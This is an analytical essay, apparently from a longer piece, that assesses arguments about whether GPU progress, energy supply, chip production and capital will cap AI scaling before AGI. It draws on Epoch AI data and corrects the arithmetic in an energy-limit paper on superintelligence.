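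Dettmers also argues that human brains cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy for two bigger brains, her own and her baby's, and that digital computing is close to the same kind of limit. But the limit on brains comes from how much energy one body can absorb. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain, and its owner can build another one.

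### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. After that, he writes, manufacturers added features that each brought a one-time gain: 16-bit arithmetic, matrix-multiplication units, high-bandwidth memory, faster copying of data within the chip, and finally the 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Half of the features on his list are older than the peak they supposedly followed. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs gained 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

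Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, leaving out formats shorter than 16 bits. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, FP16 speed rose 69 percent a year and launch price rose 23 percent, so speed per dollar rose about 37 percent a year. Some of this was a one-time gain, because 16-bit arithmetic and matrix units together raised speed roughly tenfold. Without that gain, speed per dollar would still have grown about 21 percent a year over the 18 years. Rahman likewise finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed alone grew 36 percent a year, and that matrix units and shorter formats added further gains.

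These trends include many years before 2018, so they cannot show whether progress stopped then. Epoch AI's more recent figures are based on the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so doubling the speed by halving the bits does not count as an improvement. By this measure, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year after inflation. NVIDIA's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

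The P100 is a generous starting point, because it had no matrix units. The A100 of 2020 had them, and Epoch AI's figures show how much value later chips offered by comparison:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (A100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| A100 | 1 |
| H100 at its 2023 price | 1.3 |
| H100 at its 2025 price | 1.5 |
| GB200 | 2.7 |
| GB300 | 3.6 |

The GB300's lead over the GB200 may come mainly from the 4-bit format. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this generation's GPU runs about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual two, so multiplying by the number of bits does not fully remove the advantage. From the A100 to the GB200, value still rose by about 25 percent a year, though this is much slower than 49 percent.

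Dettmers's claim looked stronger for a time. The H100 at first offered only slightly more performance per dollar than the A100, and the average across all chips rose just 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. That average then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

Chip prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers more than three times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB200, largely because Google pays close to the cost of production while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if chips did not improve.

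Rubin, which came out after the essay, continues the improvement. It is about nine times as fast as an H100 in FP8. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a Rubin is better value if it costs less than about $230,000. Owning and operating one for five years at $3.57 an hour costs only $156,000, including electricity and its share of the building. In FP16, Rubin is four times as fast, so the break-even price is about $105,000, which is probably still well above what the chip costs.

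Dettmers has a better case on memory. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 13 years.

Manufacturers have recently made more progress on this problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Dettmers had named better high-bandwidth memory and packaging as the two improvements still to come, and they have turned out to bring large gains.

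He is also right that shorter number formats can bring little further gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that manufacturers can keep gaining speed this way. They also show that the 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's best GPUs has fallen since 2022, as the company gives priority to the arithmetic that AI uses. Manufacturers cannot repeat that shift indefinitely either. Future gains will have to come from better circuits, memory and packaging. The CMOS efficiency limit leaves room for them, since its central estimate is about 240 times Rubin's efficiency in FP4. GPUs kept improving after 2018, though future progress may well be slower than in the past decade.

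### One or two more years of scaling

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Dettmers is therefore right that developers cannot rely on better chips to offset the cost of larger models. But this was also true before 2025, because chips have never improved fivefold in a year, so spending must already have been growing exponentially.

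By a rough calculation, repeating one of the largest known training runs (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) on Rubin GPUs at 20 percent of their FP16 peak would cost about $620 million. If training compute grew 3.5-fold a year, the cost would reach $93 billion after four years and over $300 billion after five. Few if any companies could pay that for a single model. Growth at the present rate will therefore probably end around 2030 for lack of money, a few years later than Dettmers expects.

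Test results from 2026 show no plateau so far. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. The trend still held in November 2026, eleven months after the essay. Dettmers's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still prove correct.

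The same figures fit his principle fairly well. The score rises by a constant amount each year while training compute grows fivefold, so progress is linear while resources grow exponentially. Better algorithms and other changes also improved the models, so compute accounts for only part of the gain.

The principle applies to reaching a level of performance for the first time; reaching it again quickly becomes cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year, although much of the improvement in the best scores came from more expensive models. If the first AGI cost $1,000 an hour to run and its price fell fivefold a year, it would cost $8 an hour three years later. An AGI that is too expensive at first might therefore not stay so for long.

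### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, replied to Dettmers within days. He is also a vice president at Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so benefits if customers expect progress to continue. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and running the finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Today's models also lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and smaller clusters than are now available.

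The first point has a strict limit. A training run that uses 20 percent of peak speed can become at most

1 / 0.2 = 5

times as fast through better use of the same chips. Reaching 100 percent is unrealistic, and at 50 percent the gain would be 2.5-fold. Since training compute has been growing fivefold a year, even perfect utilisation would replace only one year of growth.

Raising utilization during inference from 5 percent to 100 percent would be a larger gain, 20-fold. But most of the unused capacity is due to processors waiting for data from memory, and better software can remove only part of that wait.

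Fu also mentions training in FP4, which would roughly double the speed of chips that now train in FP8. Combined with perfect utilisation, this would give a tenfold speedup, in line with his claim that better software and hardware design can deliver the next order of magnitude. Developers can make these gains only once, as with the features Dettmers lists.

His point about newer hardware adds somewhat more. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running at 20 percent of its peak FP16 speed, it could perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, nearly five times as much as the largest known training runs. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could perform 11 times as much as those runs in the same time.

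If developers achieved the full factor of ten and also used all of Colossus 2 for one model, training compute could rise by a factor of almost 50. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take less than two and a half years. Fu gives good reasons to think scaling will not end in 2026, but they don't show that another 50-fold increase is enough for AGI.

The two men disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, they agreed that what matters is how useful AI is and how widely people adopt it. Both recommended AI agents for everyday work, and Fu said agents could already help write the low-level GPU programs he specialises in. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as AGI and how many more years hardware will keep improving quickly.

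### The energy argument against superintelligence

Unlike Dettmers, Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, do estimate how much hardware a very intelligent machine would need. Their preprint, which they updated in 2023, concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, rather than AGI. They calculate its power consumption as

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

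E_brain is the power of a human brain, assumed to be 12 watts. The factor f is the ratio of the energy a computer needs to the energy a brain needs for the same work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them.

They set G at 8 million, assuming that 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people spend a tenth of their time planning and coordinating what humanity does. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With f at 2.7 × 10¹⁴, the result is

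12 × 2.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁶ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²² watts.

The United States had a generating capacity of 1.2 × 10¹² watts in 2022, so the machine would need over 60 billion times as much. Stiefel and Coggan also give an optimistic case, in which the machine only has to surpass one person and f is a thousand times smaller. The machine would then need about 10¹³ watts, eight times the American capacity.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which is derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts and more than eight hours. Scaled up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts. The value of f is the ratio of this power to the brain's, multiplied by how many times slower than real time the simulation ran.

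Both steps contain mistakes. Eight hours is about 29,000 seconds, so the simulation ran about 3 × 10⁴ times slower than a brain, not 3 × 10⁵ times as they state. And 2.7 gigawatts is 2.25 × 10⁸ times 12 watts, not 9 × 10⁸ times. Their measurements therefore give an f of about 6.5 × 10¹², roughly 40 times lower than the value they use. With that correction, their optimistic case needs 230 gigawatts, a fifth of American capacity in 2022, so it no longer supports their claim that any reasonable assumptions imply a need for far more power than a large industrial country has.

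The larger problem is basing f on a biological simulation. The table shows how the result changes if f instead comes from the estimates of the brain's computing power, with the computation running on Rubin chips in FP16 and G and s unchanged.

| Basis for f | f | Power to match one brain | Power for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, as published | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 7.8 × 10²² W |
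| Blue Brain, corrected | 6.5 × 10¹² | 7.8 × 10¹³ W | 1.9 × 10²¹ W |
| Very detailed neuron model (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 3.8 × 10⁷ | 450 megawatts | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ W |
| High end of Carlsmith's range (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) | 3,800 | 45 kilowatts | 1.1 × 10¹² W |
| Carlsmith's best guess (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 38 | 450 watts | 11 gigawatts |

By Carlsmith's best guess, the chips for a machine three times as capable as 8 million people combined would need 11 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of American generating capacity. No other input affects the result nearly as much as f. Replacing f lowers the published result by a factor of seven trillion, while setting both G and s to 1 lowers it by a factor of 24 million.

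Stiefel and Coggan defend their choice by arguing that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure, but think that simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". They also don't accept AI's successes in limited fields as evidence, so a capable language model would not by itself change their minds. But counting every part can greatly overstate the computation a task requires, as in Carlsmith's example of the V100 chip. The AI systems of 2026 also already do hours of skilled software work on a tiny fraction of the power that the Blue Brain figures imply for simulating one brain.

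Their conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "hard limit" suggests. They say superintelligence is possible in principle but out of reach for present semiconductor technology, and they suggest imitating biology more closely. If their value of f were right, both superintelligence and a copy of a single brain would need too much energy on today's chips. But their equation is no obstacle to AGI if Carlsmith's best guess is right.

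Online forums have a simpler version of the energy argument. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* puts the energy use of 2020 transistors at about a thousand times the Landauer limit and predicts that progress will slow within 10 to 20 years unless algorithms improve. Commenters replied that algorithms have been improving all along. In the discussion of a related post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, one commenter argued that a computer could use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain to match it and still cost less to power than the minimum wage in many countries. That is a little too optimistic, since this would take 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But by Carlsmith's best guess, a Rubin needs only about 22 times as much energy as a brain, which costs less than 5 cents an hour.

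### From one chip to all chips

A limit on each chip rules out AGI only if something also limits the number of chips or the power to run them. Companies already own AI chips with the combined speed of roughly 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in FP16, according to the sum of Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025. By Carlsmith's best guess, that is enough to match 20 million human brains. It is also almost three times his upper limit for one brain, which is based on Landauer's principle.

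Forethought estimates that chip production could eventually grow about 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. In early 2025 it put data centres at 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use, and AI at 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of all electricity. Forethought assumes that this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold:

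100 × 3,000 = 300,000.

Solar power stations in space could add another factor of a billion. Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human constraints, so these are estimates of what physics allows rather than forecasts.

The electricity shares are now out of date. The chips sold by the end of 2025 use an average of about 500 watts for each H100's worth of speed. Twenty million H100 equivalents would draw 10 gigawatts, or 25 gigawatts including the rest of the data centre, using Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 2.5. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so AI's share would be about 0.7 percent if all these chips were installed and running at full power. The same method gives 0.3 percent for the end of 2024, which agrees with the top of Forethought's range.

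Starting from 0.7 percent, AI's share can grow only 14- to 43-fold before it reaches 10 to 30 percent. Combined with the 3,000-fold increase in energy, this leaves room for about 40,000- to 130,000-fold growth, which is less than before because the industry has moved closer to a limit that has not changed.

The factor of 3,000 is far less realistic than the factor of 100. Three thousand times today's electricity is about 10¹⁶ watts, and sunlight delivers roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ watts to the Earth's surface. Solar panels that convert 20 percent of that sunlight would have to cover more than half the planet, including the oceans. Nobody would want this, but it shows that the physical limit is far above today's electricity use.

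Much smaller increases would be enough to meet most estimates of the hardware AGI needs. The hypothetical system that performs 10²⁴ FLOP/s would need 50 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It would use a little more than 30 percent of the world's electricity with present chips, but less than 4 percent with chips ten times as efficient, an improvement well short of the central estimate of the CMOS limit.

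### What holds back supply in 2026

In practice, buyers in 2026 cannot get as many chips as they want. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, held back production of AI chips in 2025, but the supply of processor silicon did not. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, summarising an essay in The Economist, lists shortages of GPUs, memory chips and ordinary processors, too little investment by suppliers, and political opposition to increasingly unpopular data centres.

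Factories can expand, but this takes time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second quarter. Their combined speed doubled because the newer chips are also faster. Across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

Electricity takes longer to arrange. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build. It also needs a power plant and a grid connection of the same size. Owners can build their own generators if the grid cannot serve them in time, but the factories that make turbines and transformers also have limited capacity.

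Capital may become the tightest constraint. Epoch AI reports that investment by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and its *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. Companies can sustain this growth only while investors expect revenue to follow. If AI disappointed its customers for a year or two, funding could run out long before electricity supply became the limit.

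None of these shortages is a physical limit on computing. A memory factory's maximum output depends on the size its builders chose, and the power a grid connection can carry depends on the equipment installed there. Opposition from neighbours and investors depends on what they think AI is worth. But physics determines how much energy the chips need, so it affects how much each constraint matters.

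The shortages do make slower growth likely. If the total computing power of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, their electricity use will rise by about 80 percent a year. Starting from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2025, AI would use a tenth of the world's present electricity by the middle of 2030 and almost a third by 2032. Power companies are very unlikely to expand that fast, so growth in computing will probably have to slow at around the same time as growth in spending.

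A slowdown would matter most if training AGI required far more compute than developers could afford by then. They would have to find better algorithms or wait for cheaper chips, and either could take decades. Running AGI would be less of a problem, because installed chips would remain available. Colossus 2 alone performs about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP16, enough to run 15,000 copies of a human-level system even at the high end of Carlsmith's range.
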